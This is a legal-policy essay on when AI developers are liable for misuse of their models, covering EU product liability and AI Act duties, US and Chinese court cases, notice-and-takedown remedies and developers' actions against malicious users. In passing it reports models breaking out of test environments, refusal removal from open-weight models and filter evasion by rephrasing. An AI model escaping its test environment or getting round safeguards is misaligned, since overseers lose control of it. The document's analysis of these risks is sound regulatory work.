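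Fabergé could hardly have traced everyone who owned its cologne. The developer of a closed model can message every account holder within minutes, so it would easily meet the conditions that people can be identified and reached. But warning users does little to protect the people some of them intend to harm. Section 10 requires only a warning, and under section 11 a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily and conducts it carelessly. Neither section clearly requires a developer to close accounts or add a safeguard, though either would usually do more than a warning to stop a criminal.

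American manufacturers of consumer goods must also report dangerous products to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires them to report immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure may normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The rules also treat the company as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have revealed, and list the foreseeability of misuse among the factors in deciding whether a product is defective.

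The Act covers "articles", and it is doubtful whether a chatbot that people use over the internet is one. Ramakrishnan argues that a self-interested AI developer has less reason to test its products because AI has no comparable regime. Test results can become evidence that the company knew of a risk, and can even expose it to punitive damages. Manufacturers in other industries have the same worry, but possible sanctions from a regulator give them a reason to test and disclose anyway.

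### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still arguing about. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider, among other things, whether a product continues to learn after release.

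Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. These examples are mistakes, and the directive does not say that a product is defective merely because a criminal can use it. But if a product is defective, Article 13 does not allow the manufacturer's liability to be reduced on the grounds that a third party also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness.

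A manufacturer remains responsible for a product for as long as the product is within its control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), this includes any time when the manufacturer can still supply updates, directly or through someone else. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that a software company may be liable for faults that appear after supply, including those caused by its updates or by its failure to issue a necessary patch. A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the defence fails if the defect became discoverable after release while the product was still within the developer's control. National governments may limit this defence further under strict conditions.

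A closed model remains under its developer's control for as long as the service runs. The developer's control over an open-weight model is less clear, because the developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone install it. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer under the directive, so someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells the result could be liable for it.

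It covers only death, personal injury (which now includes medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used exclusively for work. A pensioner who loses only money to an impostor has no claim under it. A pupil who develops a recognised psychological illness after a classmate makes a sexual image of her might have a claim if she can show that the image generator was defective.

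The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them into national law. Models released before then stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation and that ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, though its government had indicated it would meet the deadline. People generally cannot use a directive to sue private companies until a member state has adopted it. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline would therefore have to rely on existing national law, which judges must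 interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Whether an AI model is a product in America

The leading American ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the developer argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. The court rejected this argument in May 2025 and let most of Garcia's claims continue.

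Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability in the U.S*, explains the ruling by comparing the app to a book of sonnets, which is a product even though the poems in it are not. Garcia could therefore bring claims over the app's lack of age checks and of effective tools to exclude indecent content, and over its developers' decision to make it seem human, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations. The court also let her pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google's language model was central to the human-like qualities that made the app defective.

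The case settled before any court decided whether the app was defective. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling established. Ramakrishnan reads it as holding that such chatbots are products, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling may also be of little use to victims of misuse, because a missing age check is part of an app's design, while instructions for making a poison look much more like the poems.

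Courts have disagreed on whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is one. In California, a federal judge treated some features of social media platforms as products in 2023, but a state judge ruled the same year that the platforms themselves were not. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found for the plaintiff in March 2026, holding Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, even though the court had refused to extend product liability to social media.

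In lawsuits against OpenAI, courts may next decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases about psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in those cases as a "software based service". Florida's attorney general included a strict liability claim in a suit filed in June. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a university shooting, partly because it says ChatGPT is not a product. Members of Congress have proposed settling the question by statute.

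Plaintiffs have good reason to want chatbots treated as products. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, explains that a claim about a defective product may avoid both Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. But she points out that a chatbot's answers depend on both its design and the user's input, so it can be hard to tell whether the design or the way someone used it caused a harm.

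### Why users have an easier claim than strangers

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's case in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, partly because whether ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and whether it encouraged harm to others may be different questions. The judge did not decide whether either claim was sound.

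The son's estate probably has the easier product claim, although his mother was the innocent victim. He was the consumer, and the alleged defect is in how the chatbot treated him. His estate still has to prove that the chatbot caused his death. In another suicide case, OpenAI responded that the user was already mentally ill. The mother's estate must also overcome the argument that her son's crime, not the product, caused her death.

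Courts allow people who never used a product to sue its maker. Nancy Moran, for example, did not pour the cologne. In *Quinn v. Ge* (2026), the Supreme Court of Maryland held that a person exposed to asbestos dust on the clothes of a worker in their household need not prove a separate duty in a strict liability claim over the product's design. But much of product law still depends on what consumers expect, which makes claims harder for people who are not consumers of the product. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a fertiliser company, and a federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the expectations of the injured people should have counted.

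He adds that users and strangers often want different things from an AI model. Training an image generator to produce less pornography reduces the chance that someone will use it to make sexual pictures of a real person, but it also frustrates users who want lawful pornography. A jury that focuses on whether users got what they expected may overlook the person depicted.

Many of the precautions that protect strangers fall outside a product's design. If a developer's employees ignore signs that a customer is planning an attack, the model may have worked exactly as intended. If someone steals a model because its developer stored it carelessly, the developer has not sold or distributed anything, so product liability does not apply. Negligence can cover both situations, which is why Ramakrishnan thinks product liability can only supplement negligence.

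Strangers therefore have good reason to bring both negligence and product liability claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), an anonymous woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), pleads negligence as well as defective design and failure to warn. Some states do not allow this combination. In *Arcadian*, the Third Circuit held that New Jersey's product liability statute had absorbed the Port Authority's negligence claim because that claim was entirely about a defective product. If a court in such a state decides that an AI model is a product, a stranger whose complaint is about the model itself may lose the better-suited negligence claim.

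## How a duty to respond to reports would work for an AI model

Negligence and product liability can apply before anyone complains, but a duty to respond protects people only if reports reach the company and the company can act on them usefully. The most detailed proposal for such a duty concerns false statements about real people. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) asks when a company should be liable if its chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to someone. In these cases the user has usually asked an honest question and the model has malfunctioned, so nobody is misusing it. The proposal still shows what a company can do about an output after a complaint, and why that is harder when the user is the wrongdoer.

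### Notice and blocking

An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Most private individuals need to prove only negligence. When designing a model, a developer will hardly ever know that the model will produce a particular falsehood about a particular person.

Volokh argues that a complaint can alert an AI company that its program is probably making false statements. He gives the example of a man he calls R.R. in his Volokh Conspiracy post *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. R.R. tells the company that its program attributes quotations about him to publications that never printed them, and that there is no record of the federal prosecution it describes. An employee could confirm the first point with two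 database searches. If the company then lets the program keep repeating the story, it does so knowing that the story is probably false.

He compares the company to a newspaper. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a paper could be liable partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. He also compares it to a bookshop that has been told about a defamatory book.

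The company would add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, and would not have to alter the model itself. The filter would use a table of assertions that the program should not make, and the company would add an entry for each valid complaint. Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some reworded accusations, but the law would require only reasonable steps. He would not make the company investigate a genuine dispute, such as one over an allegation that the program has accurately repeated from a credible source.

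Volokh also expects few people to try to get around such a filter, because most people who ask about R.R. want the truth, and anyone who tricks the program into accusing him will have little reason to believe the result. A fraudster, by contrast, wants the forbidden output and will rephrase the request until he gets it, so a filter against fraud has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it.

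Volokh's scheme also allows for liability without an earlier complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests that a private individual might sue over a careless design, for example because the program did not recheck an accusation before displaying it.

John Goldberg, the tort scholar who wrote about "negligent enabling" with Zipursky, agrees with most of this in a review on Jotwell, but he doubts that many victims would win. Someone who can prove that an employer rejected them because of a chatbot's false answer has a strong claim, but a person who hears from a friend that a chatbot calls them a thief, and doesn't know who else has seen the answer, will struggle to prove that it did any damage. Goldberg also thinks Congress may give AI companies an immunity like Section 230 after a few expensive judgments. He therefore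 worries more about too little liability than too much.

Some businesses can prove their losses. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, customers cancelled contracts with the solar company Wolf River Electric after Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, included a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River. The solar company is claiming more than $100 million.

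### A case without a complaint

The first major American ruling did not test Volokh's theory, because the plaintiff, a radio host named Mark Walters, had never complained to OpenAI. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. After several attempts, it produced an accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was false.

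Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) sets out the Georgia court's three grounds. A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not proved negligence, let alone actual malice. He had admitted that he suffered no damage.

Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was negligent. The judge replied that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would be strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts led the industry, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

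To prove actual malice, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI knew this specific output was probably false, not just that a chatbot sometimes errs. If he had requested a correction, OpenAI might have known this, at least when the chatbot repeated the statement later. Georgia law also denied him punitive damages because he had not requested a correction.

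### Cases in which the company had been told

In August 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck settled a lawsuit against Meta over false statements by its AI. He then sued Google, after complaining to it repeatedly. By his account, he first raised the problem on the social network X in December 2023, and a Google employee wrote to him that day. She told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent Google's legal department written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He alleges in his lawsuit that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October, including claims that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man in the leg.

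In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case. Under Delaware law, a case can proceed at this stage if the plaintiff could conceivably succeed. It was possible that the notices had identified the same falsehoods and had reached the people responsible for the tools, who did nothing. The judge had not seen the notices and did not find that Google had ignored a proper one.

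The case also raises the question of whose knowledge counts, which divided the Supreme Court in the context of schools. A public figure must show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, but no Google employee wrote these sentences. Google objected that the notices had gone to its lawyers instead of its engineers. The judge would not assume that the lawyers had no part in policing what the tools produced.

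A Munich court went further in May 2026. LG München I (2026) records that two publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February that an AI Overview associated them with subscription scams. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they submitted. A search on 10 February produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google later argued in court that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation.

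German law makes an ordinary search engine liable for other people's pages only after it has notice of a clear violation. The Munich court held that this protection did not cover Google's AI Overview, because the overview made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the court as calling these claims "the defendant's own statements". Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reads the ruling as imposing direct liability, which requires no notice. Chambers' *Defamatory AI Summaries* instead reports that the court thought notice might still be necessary but considered the publishers' request sufficient. The injunction is provisional, and Germany's highest civil court is due to consider a related case.

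### Nothing to take down

Copyright notices and requests under the Take It Down Act identify an item that a company stores and can delete. A company can't delete a chatbot's next answer in the same way, because the chatbot hasn't generated it yet. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that a language model usually predicts a sequence of words instead of copying a stored text, so it may make up something new each time someone asks.

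On Starbuck's list, the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 appears four times in under two weeks. The accusations of sexual misconduct have variously involved several women, a minor, a girl in a youth group and people in the music industry, so a filter for one version would miss most of the others. The Munich court issued its injunction even though the disputed texts had stopped appearing, because nothing prevented the system from generating them again.

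A developer can delete a saved conversation or a picture in a user's gallery, but the model can make another just as easily. The developer's other options differ in what they affect and whom they inconvenience. The times given here are approximate.

| Remedy | What it can stop | Time needed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | One user, until they open another account | Minutes | An innocent user loses access if the report is wrong |
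| Output filter | A listed name, claim or image, and close variants | Hours or days | It blocks harmless mentions |
| New classifier | Similar requests from any account | Days or weeks | It flags honest users whose requests look similar |
| Retraining | The model's readiness to help with a class of misuse | Weeks or months | The model may refuse related harmless requests |

A filter is a quick way to respond to a report, but it can block accurate answers as well as false ones. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. By late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write his name. That stopped the libel, but it also prevented ChatGPT from naming him as the whistleblower or discussing anyone else called Brian Hood.

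A classifier is a program trained on examples to recognise a kind of request or answer. One trained on one gang's messages can detect another's, but even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose people send a chatbot 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are for this kind of fraud. A classifier that catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will find 950 fraudulent requests and flag about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct, so the company needs further checks before it blocks a flagged request or closes a flagged account.

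Retraining can make the model itself refuse the kind of request that was reported, which also protects people who use the model through another company's app. But retraining rarely erases what the model has learned, so a cleverly worded request may still succeed.

A notice rule must therefore specify how far the company's response has to go. If the company only has to close the reported account, its burden is light, but the next victim gets little protection. If one report obliges it to build a classifier, the rule becomes a duty to anticipate a second gang's misuse once the company learns of the first.

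### Copies that a report cannot reach

None of these remedies works on an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. Suppose the company published the weights on 1 March and 50,000 people had downloaded them by 2 May, when the police reported the gang that posed as stranded grandchildren. The company could withdraw the file and ask other sites to do the same, which would make new copies harder to find. It could also publish a safer version, much as a manufacturer recalls a dangerous heater. But a recall depends on owners wanting the safer product, and the gang would have no reason to replace a copy that already does what it wants.

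A duty that begins with notice would therefore require very little of the developer of an open-weight model, except perhaps that it use the report when preparing its next release. Precautions can affect downloaded copies only if the developer takes them before publishing the model. American copyright law has tended to reinforce this difference. Anderson explains in a student note for a New York University law journal that a developer is better protected from liability if it has no continuing relationship with its users, because courts then treat the model more like a video recorder that has already been sold. Keeping that relationship in order to improve safeguards exposes the developer to more liability.

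### What Chinese courts expect a platform to know

Two leading Chinese cases on an AI company's knowledge involve Ultraman, a giant Japanese superhero. LegalTech Talk's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform* describes the first, which the character's Chinese licensing company brought in Guangzhou in December 2023. Users of a website could type "Ultraman" and get a close likeness of the character. The site's operator argued that another company had trained the model.

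The Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator directly liable for copyright infringement. According to Mondaq's *The Guangzhou Internet Court Concludes First Instance Hearing*, the court also found that the operator had failed to take reasonable care, partly because it had no system for receiving complaints. On this view, a company has to prepare for notices before the first one arrives. The court awarded 10,000 yuan but refused to order the deletion of training data, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices*.

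In the second case, users of a Hangzhou platform had trained and shared Ultraman "LoRA models", small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular character reliably. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* reports that the court did not require the platform to review everything its users uploaded. It nevertheless held that the platform should have known about the infringement, for several reasons:

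- The platform earned membership fees and encouraged users to publish their models.
- Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works".
- The add-ons made the output predictable, and other users could reuse them.
- The platform blocked the material after the lawsuit began, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

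The platform argued that it already had a notice-and-takedown procedure, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. It still had to pay 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court also found it liable in December 2024. The court could order the platform to delete the add-ons because they were stored files, unlike a chatbot's answers. The order also required steps to prevent further infringement, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026).

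The Hangzhou court's last reason is awkward because it turns a company's prompt response into evidence against that company. To avoid this problem, American federal courts generally exclude later repairs as proof of negligence, though they may admit them if the company disputes that the precaution was feasible.

A Shanghai court reached a different result in November 2025, in a case about the fictional character Medusa. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the court cleared the platform, which had a complaint procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement, because there was no evidence of fault. The rulings are compatible if a complaint procedure is enough for ordinary infringement but not for a famous character on the platform's own homepage. That standard is close to the American idea of red-flag knowledge, and it requires much less of a company than searching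 for every misuse.

### General and specific knowledge in American copyright suits

American courts have considered how specific an AI company's knowledge must be. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging in part that they had contributed to copyright infringement by users who obtained its articles through ChatGPT and similar products. The companies replied that they knew at most that infringement was possible, not that any particular user had infringed. In April 2025 Judge Stein allowed the claim to continue. As Anderson recounts, he found it plausible that the companies knew or had reason to know that users were infringing, and he stressed the companies' continuing relationship with those users.

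In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers complained that the chatbot Claude reproduced song lyrics. A California judge dismissed their contributory claim in March 2025, largely because they had not adequately alleged infringement by users other than their own investigators. The publishers amended the claim, relying partly on the safeguards Anthropic had built against requests for lyrics, and the judge let it continue in October. Building a filter shows that a company expects certain requests. If it also proves guilty knowledge, the company might have been safer without the filter. The *Zeran* court objected to notice liability partly for this reason.

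Both rulings came before *Cox*, and ignoring a notice is no longer enough to make a developer liable for its users' copyright infringement. The publishers and the newspaper would need to show that the developer encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, which is hard when a chatbot has many lawful uses. Copyright owners can still argue that the developer itself makes the infringing copy, as the Guangzhou court held. *Cox* does not affect defamation law, so a notice may now matter more in a suit like Starbuck's than in one over lyrics.

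### How developers respond to malicious users

Developers already act against misuse without a statutory duty to respond to reports, and they publish details of selected cases. Many of these cases begin with the developer's own monitoring. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic closed the accounts and built a classifier to detect similar activity. In mid-September it detected hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state using the same tool against about 30 targets. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and closed accounts as it found them.

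Other cases begin with a tip or a publication. In August 2024 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts used to write material for an Iranian influence operation, about a week after Microsoft published findings about the operation. Such a report is far more useful than an ordinary complaint because it comes from specialists who can link websites, accounts and methods.

Google has combined several remedies. In November 2025, it described experimental malware that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code. Google disabled the assets connected with the malware, then used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

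Readers can't easily judge from such reports how well response works overall. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can have a few accounts or many. The companies choose which cases to describe, and cannot describe those they have missed. Ten days from detection to a full understanding is fairly quick for a complicated investigation. Victims also need to know how long the misuse had gone on before anyone detected it, which is harder to establish.

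Responding to misuse can still help developers anticipate it better. In a passage Volokh quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had first prepared for risks such as misleading political content and malware, then encountered racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products, which its early assessments had focused on less.

### Who would send the reports

A notice rule suits people who can find the problem, reproduce it and identify the company. Starbuck and the Munich publishers could find out what the AI tools were producing by typing in their own names. Music publishers can ask a chatbot for their lyrics, and the owners of Ultraman can check whether an image generator will draw the character.

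Victims of deliberate misuse usually have only what the model produced. The grandmother has a message, which a gang member could have written without AI. The man whose daughter's voice was imitated has, at best, a recording of a phone call. A pupil who finds a fake picture of herself on a social network can ask the network to remove it, but she may not know which developer to contact, because any of dozens of image generators could have made it.

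Some generators mark their output with a hidden watermark or a label, and a victim with a suitable detector could use the mark to find the developer. But labels can disappear when people copy or edit a file, a developer's detector usually recognises only that developer's mark, and users of open-weight models can often switch the marking off. Ordinary text seldom carries a usable mark.

Police officers with a seized laptop, banks that see many similar frauds, security firms and other AI companies are better placed because they can sometimes connect a harm to an account. Their reports will mostly concern misuse that is large or serious enough to investigate, so a rule that relied on them would still miss many small frauds and cases of private harassment.

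### The parts of a workable notice rule

The company would need one well-publicised place to receive reports, and would have to forward there any that arrive elsewhere. The time limit should run from the day any official channel receives a report. Otherwise the company could gain weeks by redirecting people from an email address to a form, and could later argue that the right employee never knew about the report.

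Anyone should be able to report misuse, whether or not they know which model was used. The report would include the text, image or recording, the date, and any prompt or account name the sender has. A shared reporting service could pass it to several developers, which would each check their own records. That would help the pupil with the fake picture, but it would also require developers to keep records of what users make, which would reduce everyone's privacy somewhat.

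The rule would then need a test for which reports require action. It could borrow the European test of whether the wrong would be obvious to a diligent company. A report that the model had made up a criminal conviction would usually pass once the person named had supplied court records, but a report that only disputes an opinion would not.

The first deadline, for dealing with the reported user or output, could be as short as a day or two in urgent cases. The second, for fixing the underlying weakness, would be longer because a developer needs time to test a classifier or a retrained model. Affected users should normally learn what happened and be able to appeal, unless telling them would help a suspect destroy evidence. People who knowingly send false reports should face a penalty that is enforced.

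In January 2025, the parties in *Concord* agreed on something similar for the second stage. If the publishers notify Anthropic that its safeguards are failing to block their lyrics, Anthropic must investigate promptly and reply in writing, either explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it does not intend to.

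## What AI laws require developers to assess in advance

The agreement in *Concord* sets out what Anthropic must do after a complaint about lyrics, while laws in Europe, California and New York specify what developers must look for before anyone complains. These laws cover either named kinds of harm or harm above a certain size, not every possible misuse. As a result, a frontier developer has detailed duties about nerve agents but very few about fraud.

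### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models and AI systems, the finished products companies build on those models. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is whatever the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

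The definition depends on behaviour, not motive, so it can include crimes as well as mistakes. It is easier to apply to a narrow product than to a general one. The maker of a program that sorts job applications can list the ways an employer might abuse it. A chatbot's stated purpose, however, may be little more than helping people write, which would include writing a scam letter that asks for money in the name of an invented grandchild. The developer can make fraud a misuse by prohibiting it in the terms of use, but the definition is harder to apply when a developer describes its product vaguely.

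Article 9 uses this definition in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. activeMind.legal, which reproduces the article, gives the steps that the provider must take:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
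3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

Read literally, the fourth step does not cover misuse, because the first step concerns only intended use. A provider would have to evaluate misuse but not act on it. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act more broadly, as requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and apply state-of-the-art measures. His reading makes more sense, since there would otherwise be little reason to evaluate misuse.

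However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information, according to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*. Recital 65, in the Act's preamble, encourages providers to consider giving the system extra training to address foreseeable misuse but states that they should not be required to do this, even though such training is one of the main safeguards for a language model.

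Article 9 does not bind anyone yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from the European Parliament and Council, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to commit a crime, so a different article matters more to frontier developers.

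### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely and significantly affects the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

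The developer must test such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it produce harmful results. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, it must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. Risks from use include misuse, and the duty to mitigate them requires the developer to do more than publish its findings. These duties still apply if the model is released under an open licence, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

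The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign must still comply. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess:

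- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model

Loss of control is mainly a malfunction, while the other risks largely involve misuse. The signatory must also look for further systemic risks by considering what could threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, then identifies which risks meet the Act's definition of systemic.

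For each risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with the criteria it has already set for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess the risk again. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

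One scenario might involve a biology graduate with no laboratory experience who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The developer could test whether such people plan the work better with the model than with only a search engine. If they do much better with the model, and the developer's criteria treat that as unacceptable, the developer could train the model to refuse, add a filter, and then have experts try to get past both. It would not have to predict who would attempt this or which virus they would choose.

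Of these laws' requirements, the search for further risks comes closest to a general duty to anticipate misuse. A developer could conclude that voice-cloning fraud is a systemic risk because it can spread widely, or that it isn't because no single model adds enough to the problem. The second conclusion would be consistent with the Code's list of four risks. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify them, and the AI Office can disagree.

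### Europe's first year of enforcement

The duties in Article 55 began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

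About three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests after incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments, so this first round of enforcement arose from malfunction more than misuse. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law, and in October the Commission was still reviewing replies.

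### A ban that depends on foreseeable and reported misuse

The 2026 amendments also added a rule about a much smaller kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying certain systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition plainly covers "nudification" apps, whose purpose is to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if two conditions hold:

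- Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and users can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably, taking account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The second condition requires a company both to anticipate misuse and to respond to it. A company may be in breach if it ignores complaints after release, even if it tested its generator carefully beforehand, or if it released the generator with no safeguards, even if it answers every complaint within an hour.

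The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, detecting abuse, and a procedure for handling reports. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Article 5 itself uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent", and courts will have to decide how much failure the rule allows.

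The rule also applies to open-source systems, but what a provider must do after people bypass its safeguards depends partly on how it released the system. Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining a downloaded model at home probably does, but loading a ready-made add-on, like those that reproduced Ultraman, may not.

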